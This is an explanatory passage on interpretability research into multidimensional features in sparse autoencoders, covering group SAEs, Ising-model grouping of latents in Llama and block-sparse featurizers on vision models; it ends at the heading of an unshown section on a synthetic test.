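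Whether grouping latents can recover the weekday circle also depends on the size of the SAE. The same researchers compared GPT-2 SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The smallest had a single latent that was active on all days of the week, so there was nothing to group. The largest had ten weekday latents, of which seven were each active on a single day and three were active on every day.

That arrangement combines shattering with latents that cover the whole week. The single-day latents are rarely active together, so only the relative positions of their decoder directions preserve the order of the days. In this case, decoder geometry may contain information that simple co-activation misses.

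### Why the search found so few features

Five circles from about 2,500 inspected clusters is a small yield, and two of the three concepts were the same in both models. Engels and colleagues did not know why they had found so few, and they offer several possible explanations:

- They may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters.
- Most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, while their plots and scores looked at one plane at a time.
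- The clustering may have been too weak to find some features.
- There may not be many such features.

Later work makes the last explanation less likely, at least for Llama. Bhalla and colleagues found curved shapes for age, temperature and colour in its activations, so interpretable manifolds are not limited to calendar circles. We can't infer from this how common such features are, because they wrote prompts that varied mainly in one concept, which makes its shape much easier to see than in ordinary text.

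The colours also support the explanation based on dimensions. They lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other coordinate. Any single plane shows only part of this surface, and a score averaged over several planes could easily rank the colour cluster below one with no clear meaning.

The leading components can also fail to show a circle that the network does have. Engels and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in a standard projection of the final token at layer 25 of Mistral when they looked for the answer to the weekday problems. After they used regression to subtract everything that the starting day or the duration could explain separately, the answers formed a clear circle. They could do this only because they knew what the model was computing.

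Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difficulty of seeing manifolds in SAEs to dilution, which may leave a cluster with too few of the overlapping latents to reveal the shape. This is consistent with the clustering having been too weak, but better clustering would solve only part of the problem, because some latents respond to several parts of a manifold and blur the boundaries between groups.

Engels and colleagues expected a large improvement from combining cosine similarity with a measure of how often two latents are active together. The evidence is good for the features that clustering did find, especially weekdays in Mistral. The low yield is much harder to interpret, because the method misses four perpendicular latents on a circle, so we can't use it to estimate how many circles there are.

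## Group-penalty autoencoders: an early attempt that gained little

In the summer of 2024, Josh Engels, the first author of the clustering paper, worked with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann on an SAE that would find multidimensional features during training, which would remove the need to cluster latents afterwards. After about three months they lost interest and stopped without publishing anything. When other researchers took up the same idea, Engels described his part of the work in *Negative Results on Group SAEs* (2025).

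### A penalty on blocks of latents

A group SAE is an ordinary SAE with a different sparsity penalty. Before training, the researcher divides the latents into blocks of equal size, which Engels calls groups. The loss becomes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ‖z_g‖₂, summed over the blocks g

Here z_g is the vector of latents in block g, and ‖z_g‖₂ is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With one latent per block, the group penalty is the usual L1 penalty. The idea of penalizing groups comes from older work on dictionary learning, where it produced meaningful blocks for handwritten digits and photographs.

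Suppose there are four latents in two blocks, {1, 2} and {3, 4}:

| Code | L1 penalty | Group penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0, 0) | 3 + 4 = 7 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 |
| (3, 0, 4, 0) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both codes. The group penalty is lower when the two active latents share a block, so training should favour blocks whose latents are often active together. These blocks are looser than those in a structured dictionary, because the ReLU still switches each latent on or off separately and only the penalty connects the latents of a block.

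### The test on 1,600 ellipses

Engels first tried the method on synthetic 200-dimensional activations built from 1,600 ellipses. Each ellipse consisted of the points a cos θ + b sin θ, where a and b were random unit vectors. Random vectors in 200 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the ellipses were almost circles. Each ellipse was present in an activation with probability 1 in 100, and the activation was the sum of one random point from every ellipse present, about 16 points on average.

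For comparison, he trained two ordinary SAEs with 12,800 and 25,600 latents, or 8 and 16 per ellipse, although four are enough. They found the planes of the ellipses, since projecting a decoder direction onto its plane removed less than 0.01 of its length. The number of active latents was also close to the optimum. But the SAEs recovered only about half of the variance, and the larger one placed about twice as many directions in each plane. These extra directions agree with Michaud and colleagues' result that SAEs use extra latents on circles of fixed radius. A good group SAE should have used only four directions per plane.

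The group SAEs had blocks of two latents. Both latents of a block ended up in the same plane, as intended, but they pointed in the same direction. The penalty is lower for such copies. If one latent with a value of 1 reconstructs a point, the penalty is 1. If two identical latents have values of 0.5 each, the reconstruction is the same and the penalty is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71. A dictionary made entirely of such pairs is equivalent to an ordinary SAE with half as many latents and a weaker L1 penalty.

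Engels fixed this by adding another term to the loss:

Σ ReLU(dᵢ · dⱼ), summed over pairs of different decoder directions in the same block

The term is zero when two directions are perpendicular or point away from each other, and grows as they become more alike. In some runs he also added a threshold. The directions within each block then became perpendicular, but several blocks still occupied the same plane, a problem the team never really solved.

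Engels does not explain the surplus blocks, but the group penalty may have caused them, because the latents could not be negative. A block with perpendicular directions u and v can therefore reconstruct only the quarter of the circle between them. Together with a second block, {−u, −v}, it can reconstruct the whole circle exactly, but points between v and −u, or between u and −v, need one latent from each block. Halfway between these directions, the penalty is 1.41, compared with 1 for points that need only one block. Two more blocks, {v, −u} and {−v, u}, reduce the penalty to 1 everywhere, so the loss is lower with four blocks per plane than with two. If latents could be negative, u and v alone would give a penalty of 1 around the whole circle, and more blocks would not reduce it.

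### Results on GPT-2

The team then trained group SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again with two latents per block. Engels found that, at the same sparsity, they explained slightly more variance than an ordinary ReLU SAE and damaged the model's predictions slightly less. He was not sure this result was desirable or even expected, and ReLU SAEs were no longer the strongest baseline when he published it. Versions with TopK or with gating, where a separate computation decides which latents are active, showed no such improvement. The TopK version worked especially badly, and the team did not investigate why.

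The two latents in a block were often semantically related. Engels measured this with the Jaccard similarity, the number of inputs on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is, and it was very high for many blocks. This is weak evidence of multidimensional features, because the penalty rewards latents for being active together, and two copies of one direction would also score highly. Engels saw a lot of duplication among the latents. When he plotted the planes of individual blocks, some looked somewhat interpretable, but he saw no especially interesting shapes, and he thought clustering an ordinary SAE might have found the same examples.

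For a stricter test using the known calendar circles, Engels collected text ending in the name of a month, picked the 25 latents most active on it, and reconstructed the activations from those latents alone. The months formed a circle in the third and fourth principal components for both the group SAE and an ordinary SAE.

In the ordinary SAE, most latents were active on a single month, while many in the group SAE were active on several neighbouring months. Engels thought the group SAE might be learning the plane instead of the separate months. About half of the group SAE's 25 latents also had their block partner among the 25, which would almost never happen if training had paired latents at random.

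But the months are still spread over roughly 19 blocks (about six complete pairs and 13 single latents). Both kinds of SAE needed many latents to span the planes of the months and weekdays. To see the circle, a researcher would have had to collect the latents after training, the step the group SAE was supposed to remove.

### Assigning latents to blocks

Fixing the blocks before training causes problems because some features need more than two dimensions, most may need only one, and a latent may belong to more than one feature. The weekday latents, for example, form a circle in two principal components but also vary along others. Engels wondered whether an SAE should learn a separate weekday latent for every manifold or allow one latent to belong to several blocks.

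Training may also fail to correct a bad assignment. The loss is lower when two related latents share a block, but nothing pushes them together if they start in different ones. Engels trained a group SAE on synthetic data, shuffled its latents among the blocks and resumed training, but the SAE could not move them back into the correct blocks. He suspects that the earlier synthetic runs succeeded because the data were simple enough for related latents to start out together, which is less likely with real text.

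The failure makes sense because gradient descent changes the latents' directions but not their block assignments. To swap blocks, two latents would have to rotate gradually into each other's directions, which would probably worsen reconstruction along the way.

The team considered four ways to learn the blocks:

- **Periodic reassignment.** Every so often, put latents with a high Jaccard similarity into the same block. Engels thought this was worth trying, but they never did.
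- **Runs of neighbours.** Arrange the latents in a line and treat any unbroken run of active latents as a block for that input. This was Brinkmann's idea, and it lets the block size vary. Engels believed that Brinkmann had tried it without much success.
- **Soft neighbourhoods.** Let the connection between two active latents weaken gradually with their distance along the line. Engels reports no results for this version.
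- **A learned group space.** Give each latent a position in a space of one or two dimensions, and treat nearby latents as related. Training would move the positions. Engels tested this only on a toy problem without an SAE.

For the toy problem, he placed 100 items in a plane and trained their positions on examples of which items occur together. The loss pulled items from the same pair to within 0.1 of each other and pushed other items at least 1 apart. When only one pair occurred at a time, the items separated cleanly into pairs. He then let every pair occur independently with a probability of 0.1, so unrelated pairs sometimes occurred together. The correct pairs still formed, but the points as a whole formed a ring because these co-occurrences also pulled unrelated items towards each other.

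Real activations are closer to the second case, since many features are present at once. The repulsion also requires a lot of computation, because each active latent must be compared with all the others, not just the few that are active. Engels hoped to avoid this by placing latents on a line, where near neighbours are easy to find, but latents on a line cannot easily move past each other.

### Doubts about the direction

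Engels called the results negative because they were not useful, although the method had not failed outright at a task. He would not recommend this research direction to anyone without an intuition about where a good idea might be.

Engels's main doubt was whether dictionary learning is the right tool, because a network may contain many more feature manifolds than concepts. His example was GPT-2's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. An SAE with one latent per token can reconstruct every embedding perfectly with a single active latent. But the embeddings also contain multidimensional structures, such as a rough circle of weekdays, and there are probably more of these than tokens. An SAE could therefore reconstruct perfectly and be maximally sparse without any one unit representing the circle. Engels thought that finding such structures might require studying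 circuits, the computations that connect features across a network. Riggs had been working on this, but the post does not include his results.

It was also unclear how to measure success. A block of related latents could be one multidimensional feature or several one-dimensional features that tend to occur together, and there were only a few known circular features to check against. Any new method would have to beat clustering and Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size.

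Engels did not think clustering could fully replace dictionaries. In a separate discussion of k-means, which assigns each activation to one cluster, he reported that 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance in GPT-2, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active latents. He expected clustering to do worse on larger models, where an activation may belong to several clusters at once.

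Commenters on *Negative Results on Group SAEs* appreciated the post but disagreed about what to conclude from it. One had already decided that compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, was a poor fit for the problem, and took the post as confirmation. This reads too much into the results, because the team explored only a few designs and the commenter had no complete argument.

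Another commenter had tried using group sparsity to learn hierarchies of features instead, and had also struggled on toy problems. They still expected the approach to work in some form, because it is well studied in sparse coding and works in theory. They suggested learning one direction that captures what the latents in a block share, and removing it from each latent. This might suit the cone-shaped weekday feature.

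### What later block methods changed

Structured training produced much more encouraging results two years later. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a model with 4,096 blocks of six latents each on the same layer of GPT-2. Its latents can be negative, and a TopK rule keeps the 20 blocks with the largest norms. There is no penalty on individual latents. They measured absorption, which occurs when the main latents for a concept stay weak or inactive while others represent it. Across ten families of concepts, including weekdays and months, mean absorption was 23.9%, against 46.4% for the best ordinary SAE. The block model's reconstructions preserved GPT-2's predictions slightly less well, scoring 98.7% against 99.6% or more. Engels did not measure absorption or anything close to it, so the comparison with the 2024 work is loose.

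Neither project changed the 2024 design one element at a time, so we can only infer why the later methods did better. Negative latents are a plausible reason, since they remove the incentive to use four blocks per plane. Dropping the penalty on the norm also removes the reward for duplicate directions. Block size may matter too. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced their blocks from six latents to two, the size Engels had used, absorption across the concept families rose to 43.4%, almost the level of the best ordinary SAE. TopK alone is unlikely to explain the improvement because it worked so badly in 2024, although Engels does not specify whether his version selected whole blocks.

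The later model most similar to the group SAE is the Group Lasso model of Fel and colleagues, which combines the sum-of-norms penalty with latents that can be negative. It recovered synthetic manifolds about as well as their two TopK models (all three reached an R² between 0.93 and 0.97), which suggests that the penalty alone does not prevent recovery. On an image model, however, 16-dimensional Group Lasso blocks effectively used fewer than three dimensions, while the TopK models used about ten. Fel and colleagues attribute this low use to shrinkage, and it may be a milder form of the collapse that produced Engels's duplicate directions.

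*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) reports that the released Group Lasso code switches blocks on or off without shrinking the latents it keeps, unlike the method that Fel and colleagues describe. If the released code produced the published results, those results are weak evidence about the original penalty.

The later synthetic task, from Fel and colleagues, was also much easier than Engels's. It combined 128 features in 128 dimensions, with four present at a time, while Engels's had 1,600 ellipses in 200 dimensions, with about 16 present at a time. A design that succeeds on the later task might therefore still have failed on Engels's.

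## Grouping by co-activation: Ising couplings on synthetic manifolds and Llama

Engels's team had hoped to make the grouping step unnecessary. In April 2026, Bhalla and colleagues went back to grouping the latents of ordinary SAEs after training, but they grouped them by which latents are active together instead of by decoder direction. This can keep together latents that represent the same circle but have decoder directions at right angles, which clustering by cosine similarity would separate. However, latents can also be active together without sharing a manifold.

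### Why raw co-activation misleads

The simplest measure of co-activation counts the inputs on which two latents are both active, but latents that are almost always active distort it. A latent that is active on 90% of all tokens will probably be active on about 90% of the tokens that activate a Tuesday latent, while a second Tuesday latent may be active on only a third of them. The almost-always-active latent then has the higher count, even though it carries no information about the day.

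Different concepts also occur together in text. Weather reports mention both temperatures and days of the week, so latents for the two may often be active on the same inputs without belonging to the same manifold.

Latents can also be correlated indirectly. If latents A and C each tend to be active with B, they will be correlated with each other even if they have no other connection, and a clustering method may group all three.

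For variables with a joint normal distribution, statisticians remove indirect links by inverting the covariance matrix. A zero in the inverse means two variables are independent once all the others are known. SAE codes are far from normal, since most entries are zero and none is negative. Bhalla and colleagues therefore reduced each latent to on or off and used an Ising model, which has the same property for binary variables.

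### The Ising model of on/off codes

Let sᵢ be +1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not. The Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of neurons, assigns each pattern s a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents. For a single latent, given the state of all the others, the formula becomes

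log-odds that latent i is active = 2hᵢ + 2 Σ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ

The field hᵢ accounts for the latent's overall activity rate, so a latent that is almost always on gets a large field and weak couplings. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents. When Jᵢⱼ is 0.5, switching latent j on multiplies the odds that latent i is active by about 7.4, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by the same factor.

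In the example of A, B and C, suppose the A–B and B–C couplings are both 1 and the fields are zero. A and C then have a correlation of 0.58, but their coupling is zero because B accounts for all of that correlation.

This depends on a theorem that two latents have zero coupling exactly when they are independent given all the others. The theorem requires every on/off pattern to have some chance of occurring. A TopK SAE violates that condition because it never has more than k latents active. Each active latent also leaves fewer of the k slots for the others, which can produce negative couplings between unrelated latents.

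The Ising model also does not remove every accidental link. If temperatures and weekdays often occur together and no other latent explains the overlap, their latents will have a positive coupling. Grouping then works only if the couplings within each manifold are clearly stronger than those between manifolds.

### Couplings in capture, shattering and dilution

Couplings are positive between latents that capture a manifold, because they are active together, and negative between latents that shatter it, because they exclude one another. In dilution, couplings are positive between latents for the same region of the manifold and negative between latents for distant regions.

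Bhalla and colleagues summarise this with the signed cohesion ρ, the average sign of the couplings over all pairs in a group. They combine it with the group's size and a threshold τ between 0 and 1:

| Regime | Size of the group | Signed cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | about the span dimension | at least τ |
| Shattering | much larger | at most −τ |
| Dilution | much larger | between −τ and τ |

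If seven latents each represent a separate day, all 21 pairs are negative, so ρ is −1. If each latent covers two neighbouring days, seven pairs overlap and fourteen do not, so ρ is −0.33. Whether that counts as shattering or dilution depends on τ, which the paper does not specify.

The table fits a circle around the origin less well. When four latents at right angles represent the circle, neighbouring latents are active together but opposite ones never are. Four pairs are therefore positive and two are negative, which gives a ρ of 0.33. By the sign test, this tidy solution looks more like dilution than capture.

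Exclusion is also hard to detect between latents that are rarely active. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active per token, the average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens. Two unrelated latents with that rate would coincide on about four tokens in a million, and about 2% of such pairs would never coincide in a million tokens. A Monday latent and a Tuesday latent that exclude each other would also never coincide, so they would be hard to distinguish from those unrelated pairs. Negative couplings are therefore likely to be less useful in a language model than the theory suggests, unless the sample is very large.

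### From on/off codes to candidate shapes

The pipeline of Bhalla and colleagues has five steps:

1. Run the SAE on many activations and record which latents are on.
2. Fit the fields and couplings.
3. Apply the Louvain method to the absolute values of the couplings to divide the latents into communities.
4. Run PCA on each community's latent values and look for a sharp drop in variance after the first few components, which indicates a low-dimensional structure.
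5. Decode through the latents of each remaining group and examine the shape.

Fitting the model exactly would require a sum over all 2⁵¹² on/off patterns of the 512 latents. Bhalla and colleagues instead maximised the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each latent from all the others. Xu (2026) did the same kind of fit in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, using a set of logistic regressions, one per unit. Bhalla and colleagues fitted all the parameters together with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, and required the coupling from i to j to equal the one from j to i. They used the extended Bayesian information criterion to choose the strength of the regularisation, which keeps weak couplings small. This criterion rewards a good fit but penalises each extra coupling.

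The Louvain method starts with each latent in its own community. It moves latents between communities as long as this increases the coupling weight inside communities relative to chance, then merges each community into a single node and repeats. Unlike the spectral clustering that Engels and colleagues used on GPT-2, it doesn't require choosing the number of groups. Because the method uses the absolute values of the couplings, strong exclusion counts as much as strong co-activation toward grouping two latents.

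The fourth step may discard some of the groups that the absolute values were meant to keep. If seven latents each respond to a single day, every code has one active latent, and PCA on the codes finds six equally large components instead of a drop after the first few. The same seven codes could still lie on a circle in a plane after being decoded into activation space. Checking the decoded points instead would avoid this problem.

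For the last step, Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of viewing a group, using three latents each for days and colours. These included decoding the group's latent values and projecting the original activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions. The projection recovered the continuous shape most faithfully, probably because it keeps information that the encoder sets to zero. But it also picks up any other concept that overlaps the subspace. The test prompts varied mainly in one concept, so this leakage would have been small, and it could be much larger in ordinary text.

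*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a simpler way to group latents by on/off activity. The method computes the mutual information of each pair, normalised by how variable the two latents are, and links the top 1% of pairs. The Leiden community-detection algorithm then divides the graph, and the researchers drop communities with fewer than four latents. This left 814 clusters in their SAE. The method avoids fitting a joint model, but it cannot distinguish direct links from indirect ones. It would also miss exclusion between rare latents, because two latents that are each active on 0.2% of inputs and never together have mutual information close to zero.

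### The 48-manifold benchmark

To test the pipeline where the answer is known, Bhalla and colleagues built activations in 128 dimensions from eight kinds of shape, with six variants of each:

| Shape | Intrinsic dimension | Span dimension | What differs between variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1 | 2 | radius |
| Sphere | 2 | 3 | radius |
| Torus | 2 | 4 | the two radii |
| Möbius strip | 2 | 3 | width |
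| Swiss roll | 2 | 3 | length of the spiral and height |
| Helix | 1 | 3 | pitch |
| Flat disk | 2 | 2 | radius |
| Line segment | 1 | 1 | length |

Each of the 48 instances had its own randomly oriented subspace. The researchers centred every shape and rescaled it to the same average size, because the Swiss rolls' large coordinates would otherwise have dominated the reconstruction loss. Rescaling also erased the differences among the six circles, among the spheres, among the disks and among the segments, so the benchmark contains at most 28 distinct shapes.

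Each activation was the sum of one random point from each of four random manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million such activations, with budgets of 3 to 25 active latents, and evaluated them on another million.

Separating these manifolds is easier than separating features in a real network. The span dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to 126, so all the manifolds could fit into 128 dimensions at right angles. Their random orientation makes the subspaces overlap, but Bhalla and colleagues define superposition as beginning only when that sum exceeds the number of dimensions. Because the concepts are drawn at random, no two tend to occur together, so the benchmark cannot show whether the Ising model can separate concepts that do, such as weekdays and temperatures in weather reports.

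#### The range in which capture occurs

To measure capture, they took the inputs on which a manifold was present and picked latents one at a time, each time choosing the one whose decoder direction explained the most remaining variance in the manifold's true contribution. They then decoded only the chosen latents and computed R² against that contribution. A score near 1 with as many latents as the manifold's span has dimensions would indicate compact capture.

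This score peaked at a budget of about four active latents and fell at smaller and larger budgets. The experiment included only one smaller budget, three, so the evidence for a decline below the peak is thin. The couplings suggest a higher range, because clean blocks, each matching one manifold, appeared in the coupling matrix at about 8 to 16 active latents. At lower budgets the blocks were weak because latents served several manifolds at once, and at higher budgets the blocks broke up as redundant latents accumulated.

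The second range is easier to explain. Four random manifolds span 10.5 dimensions on average, so an exact reconstruction typically needs about that many active latents. With a budget of four, each manifold gets one active latent on average, which is too few for a point on a circle or sphere. The peak at four therefore cannot mean that the SAE captures the shapes almost perfectly. The score is also strict, because two perpendicular non-negative latents recover only half the variance of a circle around the origin, however well the SAE has learned the circle's plane.

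The results at low budgets don't match the theory of shattering either. In theory, each latent covers one region of one manifold, and the resulting negative couplings form clear communities, but in the benchmark latents were shared between manifolds and the communities were unclear. So the results support the claim of a favourable middle range, but they don't confirm that grouping works well on a shattered manifold.

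Bhalla and colleagues report that grouping recovered manifold structure even outside the capture range. Decoding through the groups reproduced the topology and geometry of all eight kinds of shape, without using the true labels. They support this with plots but give no R² or rate of correctly grouped latents. The plots show that recovery is possible, but not how quickly it worsens away from the best budget or how many of the 48 instances were recovered well.

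### Manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B

For a real network, Bhalla and colleagues trained 25 SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs were of five types: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of each token. The main analysis used only the 16 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance.

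They collected activations for nine concepts: colour, temperature, age, geography, weekday, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. For each, they repeated the greedy selection from the benchmark. The variance explained levelled off only when the number of selected latents was well above the manifold's span dimension. With a compact set of latents, it would have levelled off at about that dimension, so they concluded that the SAEs dilute the manifolds.

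Some of the extra latents may belong to other concepts. The test has to rely on how activations vary across the prompts, unlike in the benchmark. The weekday prompts (about 60 for each day) also name a time, which some of the latents may represent. The published curve averages over manifolds and SAE types, so it could also hide a concept that some SAEs capture.

The behaviour of individual latents is stronger evidence of fragmentation. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents for the final digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Each responded smoothly over part of the range and overlapped with others. Goodfire gives a similar example for temperature, where a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the manifold and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other.

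Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs with one another. The decoder directions matched poorly across SAEs, as did the codes on random text, but the codes aligned strongly on inputs from a single manifold. Different SAEs therefore seem to preserve the same geometry even when their latents differ, which is encouraging for the search for groups. But strong alignment is easier to achieve on these inputs, because they vary mainly in one concept.

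### Five similarity measures on nine latents

Before searching without labels, Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to measure how closely two latents are related:

- **Cosine similarity** of the decoder directions.
- **Conditional co-activation**, the probability that one latent is active when the other is.
- **Pearson correlation** of the latents' values.
- **Pointwise mutual information**, which compares how often two latents are active together with how often they would be by chance.
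- **Ising couplings.**

They took the three best latents for each of three known manifolds: colours, days and temperature. A good measure should give high similarity for the nine pairs within a manifold and low similarity for the 27 pairs across manifolds. Judged by eye, Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the manifolds most cleanly. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to separate them.

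This is a very small test, and the choice of latents may have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. If the latents were picked with the same greedy procedure as before, each new one had to explain variance that the earlier ones had missed, which favours directions unlike those already chosen. A random sample of weekday latents would contain more near-duplicates, which cosine similarity groups easily.

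The result also gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which requires only counting. The Ising model should do better when there are always-on latents and indirect links, but nine latents selected for three unrelated concepts are unlikely to include either. This experiment doesn't test the theoretical case for the Ising model, which may still be right, since a full dictionary contains plenty of both.

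### Searching Llama without labels

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the pipeline to a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active per token. They describe no step that narrows down the latents before the fit, although there are over 500 million possible couplings between them.

The pipeline found separate communities for temperature, colours and political bias, each with a coherent shape. Political bias is an especially useful case because it has no numbers or calendar order to make its structure obvious in advance. The pipeline also found a manifold that nobody had been looking for, which seems to encode epistemic uncertainty in scientific text (how much error or imprecision a measurement has). Goodfire shows further examples and says it was surprised by how rich and specific they are.

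These examples go beyond the calendar circles from 2024, and a researcher would not readily think to write prompts for a graded scale of measurement error. But the uncertainty manifold is still a hypothesis because, unlike temperature, it had no labelled examples to check its order against, and its interpretation depends on people reading the inputs that activate it.

Bhalla and colleagues also haven't tested whether Llama uses the groups. Their steering experiments moved activations along the principal components of labelled prompts, which supports the manifolds themselves but not the sets of latents that the pipeline assembled. This matters because units can be active together without jointly doing anything important.

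Xu found an example of this when applying the binarise-and-fit recipe to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each candidate group, Xu switched off its heads and compared the damage with that from switching off five random sets of the same size. In Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, the groups passed all four tests. In OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, the clustering signal was 3.05 standard deviations above a random baseline, but switching off the group improved the model's predictions. A strong co-activation signal therefore can't replace an intervention, though this result is weak evidence of how often groups in Llama would fail, because attention heads are not SAE latents.

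### How unreliable is grouping?

Bhalla and colleagues call post hoc grouping the best tool available for now, but also an unreliable workaround. Their main reason is mixed selectivity. Many latents respond to several parts of a manifold, or to more than one concept, which muddles the co-activation signal. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, later concluded similarly that the pieces of a manifold can be reassembled only with an Ising model and extra computation.

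The successes in Llama seem to conflict with part of this argument. According to the theory, capture and shattering produce well-defined communities in the couplings, while dilution does not. The Llama SAEs are supposed to be diluted, yet temperature, colours and political bias formed distinct communities. Bhalla and colleagues point to the PCA check as the extra step that dilution requires. But that check only rejects bad communities, so the couplings must already have contained usable structure. Either these three manifolds are less diluted than average, or dilution harms grouping less than the theory implies.

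The experiments don't show how often the pipeline fails. Bhalla and colleagues had prompts for nine concepts and name three that the unsupervised search recovered. They don't report whether it also found weekdays, years or age. They also don't report how many communities passed the PCA check, or how many of those had a clear meaning. Weekdays would be the most informative case, since clustering by direction had already found them in two other models. The nine sets of prompts would be enough to estimate a rough success rate.

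Even without that number, mixed selectivity is a plausible weakness because the Louvain method assigns each latent to exactly one community. If a latent responds to both weekdays and months, one of the two groups will lack it, and the shape decoded from that group will have a gap or distortion where the latent contributed. Better coupling estimates would not solve this. A method that allows overlapping communities might, but Bhalla and colleagues did not try one.

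## Block-sparse featurizers on synthetic manifolds and vision models

Two months after the Ising study, Fel and colleagues published the block-sparse featurizer, which forms the groups during training. A featurizer is any model that splits activations into features. Unlike Engels's group SAE, the block-sparse featurizer keeps or drops each block of directions as a whole. With one direction per block, it becomes a TopK SAE whose latents may be negative.

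### From an on/off prior to a penalty on blocks

Fel and colleagues extend the additive model of manifolds by assuming that each manifold lies in its own flat subspace of b dimensions. They then choose a prior, which is the probability of each code before observing the activation. Under this prior, each block is active with a small probability p, and an active block's coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R.

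The best code for an activation x is the most probable one given x, which is the code with the lowest negative log-probability. Two terms contribute to it. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the reconstruction error contributes ‖x − x̂‖²/2σ². The prior contributes −log(1 − p) for each inactive block and −log(p/V) for each active one, where V is the volume of the ball. Switching a block on therefore adds log((1 − p)V/p), wherever in the ball its point lies. Multiplying everything by σ² gives the objective:

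minimise ½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p)

This objective penalises the presence of a manifold but not the position on it.

If 4 of 128 blocks are active on average and the radius R is 2, λ is 4.8σ² for one-dimensional blocks, 6.0σ² for two-dimensional blocks and 6.9σ² for three-dimensional blocks. Fel and colleagues conclude that a larger block must improve the reconstruction enough to justify its extra dimensions. But this depends on the units. If R is 0.5, the volume shrinks as dimensions are added, and so does the penalty. The derivation is a good argument for counting blocks, but it gives little guidance on how large λ should be.

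The uniform distribution inside the ball is not essential either. If the probability of an active block falls off exponentially with the length of its code, the same reasoning leads to the penalty Engels used, the sum of the lengths.

### Three variants and their selection rules

Minimising the objective exactly would mean comparing sets of blocks, and there are 10.7 million ways to choose 4 blocks out of 128. Fel and colleagues instead train an encoder that selects the blocks in a single pass. They propose three variants, all with a linear decoder:

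| Variant | Code before selection | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | z = Ex + e, with a separate encoder E | keep the k blocks with the longest codes |
| Grassmannian | z = γDᵀx, with the decoder D reused as encoder | keep the k blocks with the longest codes |
| Group Lasso | z = Ex + e, with a separate encoder E | shorten each block's code by a learned threshold θ and drop blocks shorter than θ |

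The vanilla and Grassmannian variants use a rule called block TopK. Suppose block A has the code (3, −4), block B has (4.5, 0.5) and block C has (1, 1). Their lengths are 5, 4.5 and 1.4. With k = 1, block TopK keeps all of A. A TopK rule that kept the two largest single latents, ignoring signs, would keep the 4.5 from B and the −4 from A, losing one value from each block. With a threshold of 2, the Group Lasso rule shortens A to (1.8, −2.4), shortens B to a length of 2.5 and drops C.

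Selecting blocks by length works only if a longer code means a larger contribution. In the vanilla variant, Fel and colleagues therefore limit the size of each decoder block. Otherwise, training could double a block's code and halve its decoder directions, making the block more likely to be selected without changing the reconstruction. In the Grassmannian variant, the directions within a block are perpendicular and have length 1, so the code and its contribution have the same length up to a fixed factor. This also rules out the duplicate directions that appeared in Engels's blocks. The directions slowly drift from these constraints during training, but Fel and colleagues found that correcting them every 20 steps was enough.

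The Group Lasso variant adds the sum-of-lengths penalty to the loss. It has no fixed k, so Fel and colleagues applied the penalty only while the number of active blocks exceeded a target.

### Why a ReLU would confine a block to a cone

None of the variants applies a ReLU to the coordinates. A ReLU would turn block A's code from (3, −4) into (3, 0), discarding the coordinate that is larger in magnitude. A block with non-negative coordinates can represent only non-negative combinations of its directions, which form a cone. If the directions are perpendicular, the cone covers a quarter of a plane, as in Engels's blocks, or an eighth of a three-dimensional space.

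Fel and colleagues report in their plain-language account of the method that removing the ReLU mattered for every variant, and that the choice of variant mattered less.

### Reading the length and the position

On an image, the length of a block's code gives a heat map of where its feature is present.

Fel and colleagues show the position by applying PCA to the block's contributions, since the block's own axes are arbitrary. They colour each image patch by mapping the first three components to red, green and blue. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, one block is active on arches. Its colour changes smoothly from red at the foot of an arch to green at the top, in both viaducts and church naves. Another block covers hands holding an object, from the wrist to the fingertips.

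Length and position separate cleanly only if every point on the manifold is equally far from the origin, as on a circle centred there. On a helix, the distance from the origin changes along the curve, so length also depends on position.

Something similar happens in Fel and colleagues' lighting experiment. They rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun and looked for DINOv3 blocks whose contributions varied with the light. One block's length closely followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, even for objects as different as a rabbit and a teapot. This is convincing evidence of a lighting feature. But the length measures the amount of light, not whether the feature is present, and a single SAE latent could in principle do the same. Fel and colleagues expected an ordinary SAE to split the feature by region and intensity, but they give no SAE result for these renders.

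### The synthetic test

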